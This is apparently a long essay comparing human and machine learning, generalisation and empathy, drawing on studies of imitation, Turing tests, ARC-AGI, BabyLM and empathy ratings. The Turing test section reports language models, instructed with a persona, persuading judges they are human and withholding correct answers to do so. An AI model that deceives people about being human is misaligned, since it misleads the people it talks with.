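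Developers can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this "crappy evolution", because it gives the network built-in knowledge and skills from which it can start reinforcement learning. The result is a different kind of mind, which he compares to a ghost. His post, quoted by lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*, describes these ghosts as imperfect replicas, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". He thinks developers can and should make them somewhat more like animals over time.

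Karpathy's best evidence is a failed project he worked on at OpenAI, a program that was supposed to learn to use websites with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward and had little to learn from. Developers now train such programs successfully, but they start from a language model.

A program that learns from rewards has to succeed sometimes, and imitation can make that possible. Suppose booking a train ticket takes 20 correct clicks in a row, with 50 possible clicks each time. A program that clicks at random will succeed about once in 10³⁴ attempts, so it will almost certainly never get a reward. If imitation has taught it to make the right click 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by playing against itself. However badly both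 sides play, one of them wins, so every game provides some information about what works.

Andrew Trask makes a similar case in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* (Trask). Human text contains the results of billions of years of evolution and many generations of culture, and he estimates that relearning all that without it might take more than 10⁵⁰ computing operations. The largest models of the time used about 10²⁶. His estimate is probably far too high, since most of evolution had nothing to do with intelligence, and AlphaGo Zero relearned and surpassed centuries of Go knowledge in days. But AlphaGo Zero could do that because a computer can simulate a game of Go perfectly in a fraction of a second, and nobody can simulate a marriage or a hospital that way.

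Sutton and Karpathy also disagree about how animals and children learn. Sutton told Patel that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without an example to copy, and that psychologists recognise no basic process of learning by imitation in animals. Patel mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing" on top of trial and error. Such copying accounts for much of the difference between what people and squirrels can do, even if it may be a small share of everything a child learns. Most people have that difference in mind when they ask about human-level ability.

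Patel raised a better objection to Karpathy's comparison. Human DNA holds only about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore seems to have given us mainly a way of learning, while imitating documents seems to give a model mainly knowledge. Karpathy answered that a network trained to predict text picks up facts but also develops general methods for recognising patterns and solving problems. He would like to keep the methods and remove many of the facts, because he suspects that models rely too much on what they remember.

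Developments since then have favoured combining imitation with learning from results. In a review of 2025 quoted by hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy attributed most of that year's progress to longer reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while the models stayed about the same size. The models learned on their own to break problems into steps and recover from mistakes, which developers could not easily have shown them by example. This supports both Sutton's belief in learning from results and Karpathy's belief that imitation is a good place to start. Sutton hasn't adopted this combined view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, and he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

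### The same model with and without a persona

If imitating people automatically made a machine resemble them, a language model should seem human without being told how. Jones and Bergen tested this in the 2025 experiment mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4.5 often passed as human (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were students and paid volunteers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

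All the language models received instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. In some games the instructions also told the model to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human.

| Machine | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
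| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | Not tested | 23% |

A few lines of instruction doubled GPT-4.5's score, but they can't have given it much more reasoning ability or general knowledge, since the network was the same. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far simpler program. The test therefore measures something other than how much a machine can do. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He also says there that the models can appear human but are not so good at working out what that would take.

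The judges' questions support this reading. Small talk came up in 61% of games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges cited style most often when explaining their decisions. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. To pass, a model has to withhold some correct answers it could give, much as Turing's imaginary machine did when it got a sum wrong.

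Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and the persona fitted that idea better than many real people did. The contest was a little unequal, because the researchers had chosen the persona after trying five different instructions, while the human players received no such coaching. Short conversations don't fully explain the result, though. In a later version with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with the persona passed as human 59% of the time, and judges identified ELIZA easily.

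A network that learned by imitating millions of writers can play many characters, but it doesn't play any particular human by default. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant, which is probably part of why it seems less human until someone assigns it another role.

### A model of human choices

In July 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on a model called Centaur, which predicts people's choices rather than imitating their writing. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then further trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict each choice.

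In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It could also predict choices in some modified experiments. For example, in one game people choose between spaceships to search for treasure, and Centaur could still predict their choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human thinking.

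Critics doubt that description of Centaur. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a short-term memory test and found that it could repeat 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions in some experiments with an instruction to always answer "J". Anyone who understood this would have answered "J" every time, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the sequences of choices, which it could use without information about the task.

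These objections count against the claim that Centaur thinks as people do, but much less against its usefulness for prediction. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets quite well for centuries using a theory that put the Earth at the centre. A model can likewise predict people's choices without reaching them the way people do. Centaur also needed millions of examples of human choices to reach its accuracy. The original Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but predicted people's choices less accurately.

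### Whether resemblance grows with ability

In games, stronger programs generally matched people's moves more often than weaker ones did, though less often than programs trained on human play. The pattern is different in reading. People spend longer on words they don't expect, so researchers can compare reading times with the probability *p* that a language model gives each word. They measure how unexpected a word is as −log *p*, which is also the penalty used in training.

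Among small models, those that predicted text better also tended to predict reading times better. But in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that within several families of models, including GPT-2, the larger versions were better at predicting the next word but worse at predicting how long people would look at it. Oh, Schuler and a colleague later traced much of this problem to rare words. For example, a large model trained on thousands of mentions of Burkina Faso's capital gives "Ouagadougou" a high probability, while most readers slow down at the word.

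More capable models resemble human readers less here because they contain more knowledge than any reader has. They may still form human-like expectations along the way, however. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the early layers of large models, which carry out the first stages of the calculation, fitted human reading about as well as smaller models did. As with Maia, the initial result was more human-like than the final one.

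The results are similar for choices about money. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. In 2024 Ryan Liu, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues asked several leading models to predict which gambles people would choose. The models' predictions followed the averages more closely than people's actual choices do. People tend to make the same mistake when they predict one another's choices, so the models resembled people in how they judged others but not in how they chose for themselves. Language models also did better than people in the card game described earlier, and behaved less like them.

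All of these models are now old, and the newest might predict people better if asked to. Knowing how people behave is itself an ability, which a more capable system should be able to acquire. A system can know how people behave without behaving like them, just as a chess coach may know which trap a beginner will fall into without falling into it.

The evidence so far suggests that a system grows more like people as it learns what people do well. Once it surpasses them, it becomes less like them wherever their behaviour depends on limits it doesn't share, such as a short memory or having read fewer books. The resemblance may last longer in Go because professionals already play so well. AlphaGo Zero's larger network was far stronger than any human, but it still matched professionals' moves slightly more often than the smaller network did.

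### How far an imitator can go

Even pure imitation doesn't limit a machine to the level of the people it copies. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes. A program that chooses moves at random in these proportions will find the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most popular move will find it every time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a network trained on games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it kept to the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a rating of about 1500.

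An imitator can improve on people by combining what many of them know, but only if they make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the most popular move is wrong and the imitator has no way to correct it. Zhang and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained on games by stronger players, rated up to 1500, possibly because those games were too similar.

To go beyond imitation, a system needs some other test of success. AlphaGo Master had the result of each game, and a language model learning mathematics has a program that checks its proofs. In both cases, imitation was only the starting point. Where nobody can check the answer automatically, Karpathy expects developers to depend on weaker methods, including imitation, or on skills that happen to carry over from other tasks. For example, no program can check whether a letter of condolence helped, and the writer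 may not find out for years. For work of that kind, human example may remain the limit for some time, although the reason is the lack of a better training method rather than anything about imitation itself.

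## Do machines learn and generalise as well as people?

Machines have gone furthest beyond what people had shown them in mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof but can't check whether, say, a letter of condolence helped. A new proof is evidence of attainment, meaning what a system can do now. It is much weaker evidence of learning ability, because it doesn't show how much training the system needed.

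### The mathematics of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős showed that a grid scaled to the right size does better, with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for nearly 80 years most mathematicians agreed.

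In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is small, but it stays the same while Erdős's extra exponent shrinks as *n* grows, so for large enough *n* the new arrangements have more pairs than his, by an ever larger factor.

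Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances, and used results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew those results well but hadn't expected them to matter for points on a plane. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt considered this the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was "exciting in itself".

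Two months later, the Jacobian conjecture was disproved in three or more dimensions. It concerns maps that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if one of these maps never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. A spiral ramp in a car park shows why this isn't obvious. Two nearby spots on the ramp are always above different spots on the ground, but a driver who goes all the way round ends up directly above where they started.

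The counterexample consists of three formulas. The shortest is

2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) this formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) it also gives 0. The other two formulas also give the same values at both points, so the map sends both of them, and a third point, to (−1/4, 0, 0). The Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere, which guarantees that the map sends neighbouring points to different points.

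The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check, but he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. For the Jacobian determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They report that Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample and credited Akhil Mathew with suggesting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with helping to find the answer.

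Systems without bodies have reached mathematical results that no person had reached, so original mathematics does not require a body. People still chose the questions. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so the unit distance proof is a best case rather than a typical result. The models had also trained on far more mathematics than any person could read.

### Chollet's measure of learning

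Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. We can't infer the same about a chess program. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which depends on four things:

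- **Scope** is the range of tasks on which we judge the system.
- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already had when it started a task.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives while learning. It can add up to more than the whole solution if the system needs to see the same thing repeatedly.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part of the solution that the practice material doesn't give away. It is zero if the test only repeats the practice.

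Leaving out some details, the measure is the average, over all the tasks in the scope, of

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn to convert dates from an unfamiliar calendar. One, a puzzler, sees ten examples and works out the rule. The other, a crammer, starts with its programmer's rules for leap years and then studies 5,000 examples, including many close to those in the test. Both get 90% of new dates right. With made-up numbers, their scores might be:

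| | Puzzler | Crammer |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Score | 1.8 | 0.09 |

The puzzler scores 20 times as high as the crammer with the same skill. If the scope also included a new card game that the crammer couldn't learn at all, the crammer's average would halve.

We have to invent the numbers because Chollet's exact definitions, like Legg and Hutter's, rely on the length of the shortest possible program, which nobody can compute in general. A more practical difficulty is deciding when learning starts. If we start measuring when a finished language model meets a new puzzle, everything relevant that it learned from text counts as priors, whereas if we start before training, the text counts as experience. A newborn baby has priors too, and the measure counts those but not the hundreds of millions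 of years of evolution that produced them.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC tests to limit the advantage of prior knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects and counting. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment.

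The organisers tested more than 400 people on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and they solved about 60% of it on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the latest contest, released on 4 December. The winning programs can run offline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September results for a leading commercial model.

| Test | Who or what took it | Score |
|---|---|---|
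| ARC-AGI-2 | Average person, 2025 | About 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner, 2026 | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 100% |

ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, though this doesn't mean that each person can solve every one. It also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model worked out the rules of each game and used its own shorthand to track them and plan. So within a single game, it usually learned from less experience than a typical person did.

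*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines how much of its earlier work the model still has at each move. OpenAI had met the same problem in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these simple games despite having proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled once the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew too long.

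Constantin's title is an overstatement, because a harness that preserves a model's reasoning doesn't supply the solutions. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. But the score measures the model and its memory together.

The contest programs depend even more on what people built around the model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The underlying network does not change while the program plays a test game. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design choices, and on Chollet's account some of these are priors that the designers supplied.

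Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using little more than the roughly 1,000 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest version of the test. It solved 44% of that version's public evaluation puzzles, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues found that people solved about 64% of the same public set on average. Much larger systems can beat people at learning a new puzzle after training on vast amounts of data, but this network, trained on very little, did not.

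### A child's words and a model's text

Suppose a child in a talkative home hears 20,000 words a day. By the age of 13, that comes to

20,000 × 365 × 13 ≈ 95 million words

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, nearly 120,000 times as many as a child hears in about 13 years. The child would need about 1.5 million years to hear them all. The ratio is probably larger for the newest models, since *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) mentions hundreds of trillions of tokens.

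This comparison exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns things a 13-year-old hasn't, such as contract law, organic chemistry and forty languages. A fairer test would train a machine on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller category. GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won in 2024. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Trained on 100 million words, it chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time, while individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. But on a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as how objects and people normally behave, it scored only about 58%, when guessing would give 50%.

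A child-sized amount of text therefore seems nearly enough for a model to learn much of English grammar, but not common sense. GPT-BERT also went through its text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes through their text and added a category in which a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback. The larger model has been trained on far more text than any child's parents have read, so this category is a weaker test of how much a machine can learn from little data.

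### Sutskever's argument

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem with them. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. The same models did very well on difficult tests.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers design training tasks to resemble the tests they want a new model to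 look good on.

One explanation for people's advantage is that evolution gave them a head start, which Sutskever accepts for sight, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so we may have inherited a great deal that helps us do both.

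Our ancestors didn't need algebra or programming. Sutskever argues that if people still learn these quickly and reliably, inherited knowledge of the subject can't be the reason, so people must have a better general way of learning than machines do.

This is a good argument against inherited knowledge of mathematics, but it doesn't rule out inherited knowledge that people can use in mathematics. Babies can distinguish small numbers of objects, and people use their sense of space to think about graphs and geometry. People also wrote mathematics textbooks for other people, so students learn the subject in a form that suits human minds. Most people don't find mathematics easy, and many still can't add fractions confidently after studying it for ten years at school, so the comparison may be with an unusually able minority. Evolution could equally have produced the better way of learning. Sutskever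 would presumably agree, since he concludes that we mainly inherited a method.

He believes machines can acquire such a method, because people show that it is possible, but he said circumstances kept him from discussing his own ideas in detail. He also said human neurons might do more computing than researchers think, which would make it harder to match.

### What 2026 adds

The unit distance proof counts against part of Sutskever's claim. A model that had only memorised the usual techniques for problems about points on a plane would not have used distant results from number theory. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also count against it, because the model had to work out each game's goal for itself. Neither result counts against the part of the claim about how much data models need, because both are compatible with an enormous amount of prior training.

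OpenAI's records of pretraining loss might seem to bear on that part. Pretraining loss is the average of −log *p* after the first stage of training, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026) published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 OpenAI models since 2022, tested on code from the company's own collection. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

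Cotra and colleagues found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year until then and has risen by about 17% a year since.

Models are clearly getting better at prediction, but that could be because they learn more from each word or because they are larger and train on more words. gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. This would explain most of the sudden improvement without a breakthrough in learning, though it doesn't rule one out.

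The measure also has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that the test data were limited.

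Patel and Han's experiment addresses the cause of improvement more directly, though on a small scale. They combined training methods and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared how much computation the resulting models needed to reach the same ability. Better text reduced the computation by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that text quality may matter less for large models, and that better methods mainly made it possible to train those models at all. They also measured savings in computation, not in words of training text, so the factor of 3.7 does not measure improvement in learning from limited experience.

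Sutskever's claim now looks too strong for short tasks with clear feedback, where the best models can learn unfamiliar rules in fewer steps than most people. It still holds for the total amount of experience that machines need. Learning on the job is harder to judge. Sutskever's ideal system is "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but can learn to be a doctor or a programmer. People learn such jobs over months and years, so a game that takes an afternoon doesn't test this ability. Frieder's program can reread its notes, as a new employee might, but after a year in the job, an employee no longer needs most of them.

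### Does a body explain the difference?

Yann LeCun argues that children only seem to learn from little data because the usual comparison counts words and leaves out what they see. His estimate runs roughly as follows. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, each carrying about one byte per second. So the child has received

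58 million seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, gets almost as much data as a four-year-old has received through the eyes, by Yann LeCun's estimate. In an earlier version of the estimate, LeCun assumed that the optic nerves carry ten times as much, which shows how uncertain the figure is.

The total also counts every byte equally. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns little from most of them, while a page of text contains a great deal of information in a few thousand bytes. More importantly, children born blind receive almost none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason well. They still have touch, hearing and movement, so having a body may matter, but the quantity of visual data can't be what makes people good at learning.

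LeCun's argument doesn't require a body either. He wants machines to learn from video, and has pointed out that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube in about half an hour. If seeing were all that machines lacked, a system could catch up just by watching.

In a study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues tested how much a neural network could learn from one child's experience. An Australian boy occasionally wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained the network on 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking life, with a transcript of what people said to him. The network learned which words tended to go with which images. For example, if someone said "ball" while a ball was in view, training made the network's representations of the word and the image more alike.

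The researchers then tested whether the network could pick the image that matched a word from a set of four. It was right 62% of the time on 22 words, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet got 67% on the same test. With pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, unlike anything in the video, the smaller network got only 35%.

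This shows that a system can begin to connect words with things using a tiny part of one child's experience, with no body and no built-in knowledge of language. Most two-year-olds can do far more, such as using new words in sentences of their own. The network also benefited indirectly from the boy's body. He turned his head towards things that interested him and picked them up, and his parents talked about what he was doing, so the video reflected choices that would be missing from the footage of a camera on a shelf.

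In 2024, one category of the BabyLM competition let entrants train models on images as well as text, and nobody beat the organisers' baseline models. This is a little more evidence that adding images doesn't automatically make a machine learn language better, at least with the methods people have tried.

Several other explanations fit the evidence about as well as having a body does. Children may inherit useful expectations about objects and people. They may have a better general method of learning, as Sutskever thinks, perhaps with a value function that lets them correct themselves without a teacher. They also choose what to look at and ask about what confuses them, and adults adjust their speech to what a child already knows. A body makes some of this easier, but a program can ask questions and run experiments without one.

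Researchers could separate these explanations by training three identical networks on the same simulated household. The first would control a simulated body, the second would only watch a recording of what the first saw, and the third would have no body but could choose any view and make any change to the household. If the first learned unfamiliar tasks much faster than the other two, that would be good evidence that having a body helps. If the third did as well as the first, and both beat the second, the advantage would come from choosing one's own experience. The kitten carousel experiment suggests that the second network would be worst at guiding movements, but it doesn't show how well that network would do at abstract tasks such as algebra.

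## Can a machine without a body or feelings empathise?

Algebra doesn't require feelings, but many people think that comforting a grieving friend properly means feeling some of the grief. If so, a machine without feelings could never do everything a good friend does. Whether a machine can empathise depends largely on what "empathy" means, and psychologists haven't settled that. The psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that everybody comes up with a definition but "nobody agrees".

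### Three kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy means working out what someone thinks or feels, and affective empathy means feeling something in response. Many psychologists add concern, a wish for the other person's good that moves one to help. People can have any of these without the others. A torturer may know exactly what his victim dreads. A newborn baby often cries on hearing another baby cry, without knowing what is wrong. Someone may send money to flood victims out of concern without sharing their fear.

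Cognitive empathy is the easiest kind to test, because a guess about someone's feelings can be wrong. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional understanding, with questions such as what a person in a certain situation would probably feel. The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56%. The test designers chose the right answers largely from theory and expert opinion, so the scores don't show how well a model can tell what a particular person feels at a given moment. Researchers could test that by comparing the model's guesses with the person's own account. But a machine without a body can have a good deal of cognitive empathy, at least when people put their troubles into words.

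Affective empathy is harder to establish. In people, researchers rely on volunteers' reports and on measurements of their bodies and brains. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave volunteers a placebo that they believed was a painkiller. The placebo made electric shocks hurt less and also weakened the volunteers' response to another person's shocks. This suggests that people feel others' pain partly through the system that produces their own pain.

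The equivalent evidence in a machine would be an internal state that is triggered by another's distress and affects the machine much as harm to itself would. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion-like patterns in Claude, one of which grew stronger when a user described a more dangerous overdose. This is limited evidence, because it shows only that the model represents the danger. Even a much closer match would not show whether the machine felt anything.

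People show concern for someone when they make a sacrifice to help, even though they could easily leave. In a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, students watched a woman called Elaine, who seemed to be getting painful electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some students could leave if they refused, while others would have to keep watching. Among those who could leave, 10 of the 11 who believed Elaine was like them offered to take her place, compared with 2 of the 11 who believed she was different. When students who believed she was different would have to keep watching, 7 of 11 offered, which suggests that they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. A machine would show concern in this sense if it gave up some of its reward to help someone when it could just as easily have ended the conversation.

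### How people rate machines' replies

Most studies of machine empathy ask people how empathic a written reply seems, which doesn't test for any of this directly. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared ChatGPT with health workers. ChatGPT got higher empathy ratings in 13 of them. Across the studies with usable figures, its average lead was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale.

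*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, who may be harder to outperform than busy doctors. Both replied to the same ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, and raters judged GPT-4's replies more compassionate. But the volunteers normally help people by telephone, where they can pause, ask a question or soften their voice. Raters also found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of untrained people whom the researchers had picked for their kind replies. The experiment is therefore better evidence about writing than about helping someone through a crisis.

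In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants to read advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending and to rate each kind of empathy separately. GPT-4 wrote half of the advice, and ordinary people wrote the rest.

None of these raters were in distress themselves. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) came closer to real life in the last of its four experiments, in which 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or an AI should reply to each. Most participants later read one reply of each kind. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used participants' own situations, but an AI wrote every reply, and the researchers told some participants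 that a person had.

| Study | Raters | Machine's replies compared with people's | Effect of a label saying that a machine wrote the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, crisis-line experiment | 247 | 0.83 points ahead on a 5-point scale, without labels | Lead shrinks to 0.38 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | On a 5-point scale, 0.67 ahead for understanding, 0.35 ahead for motivation, about level for shared feeling | Shared feeling drops by 0.33, no clear change in the other two |
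| Wenger and colleagues, fourth experiment | 140 | 0.26 ahead on a 7-point scale | Not tested, since everyone knew the source |
| Rubin and colleagues, nine studies | 6,282 | Not tested | Replies seem less empathic and supportive |

Whether a reply is labelled as human or AI seems to matter less than its wording. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a plan to repeat one of the nine studies, gives the label's effect in that study as 0.34 standard deviations, well below ChatGPT's average lead over health workers. The label probably matters more to people seeking comfort for themselves than to people judging advice to somebody else, which may be why Rubin and colleagues found a more general effect than Festor and colleagues did.

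Wenger and colleagues' comparison may be biased in the AI's favour. Participants chose whether an AI or a person would reply to each situation. They chose a person 58% of the time, and may have done so for the situations that an AI would handle badly. The people who replied were also strangers, and a sister or an old friend might have done much better.

All these experiments used models that are now old, and most involved a single exchange. APS Observer's *Teaching* makes the same criticism of many of the 23 studies in a 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy* by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night for a year may feel quite differently about it.

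### What the ratings measure

A high rating shows that a reply expresses empathy well, but not that its writer felt anything. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, the ratings changed with the label, even though an AI had written all the replies and whatever went on inside it, if anything, was the same under both labels.

Festor and colleagues asked participants whether the advice's author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations" to those of the person seeking advice. In the first experiment, people who knew they were reading an AI's advice gave it an average of 3.23 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint. Few of them can have believed that GPT-4 had been through a break-up, so they were presumably judging how the text sounded.

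Language models also express empathy in much the same way each time. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, identified ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what someone said and telling them their feelings make sense. A single sequence of these tactics fitted 83–90% of the models' replies in one set and 60–83% in another, while people's replies varied more. Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares the models' empathy to the wisdom of crowds. The average of many guesses at a cow's weight is usually closer than most individual guesses, because the errors cancel out. Similarly, a model that has learned from millions of attempts at consolation can avoid the clumsy remarks that any one person might make. On this account, a good reply from a model has little to do with fellow feeling, though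 people with feelings wrote the text it learned from.

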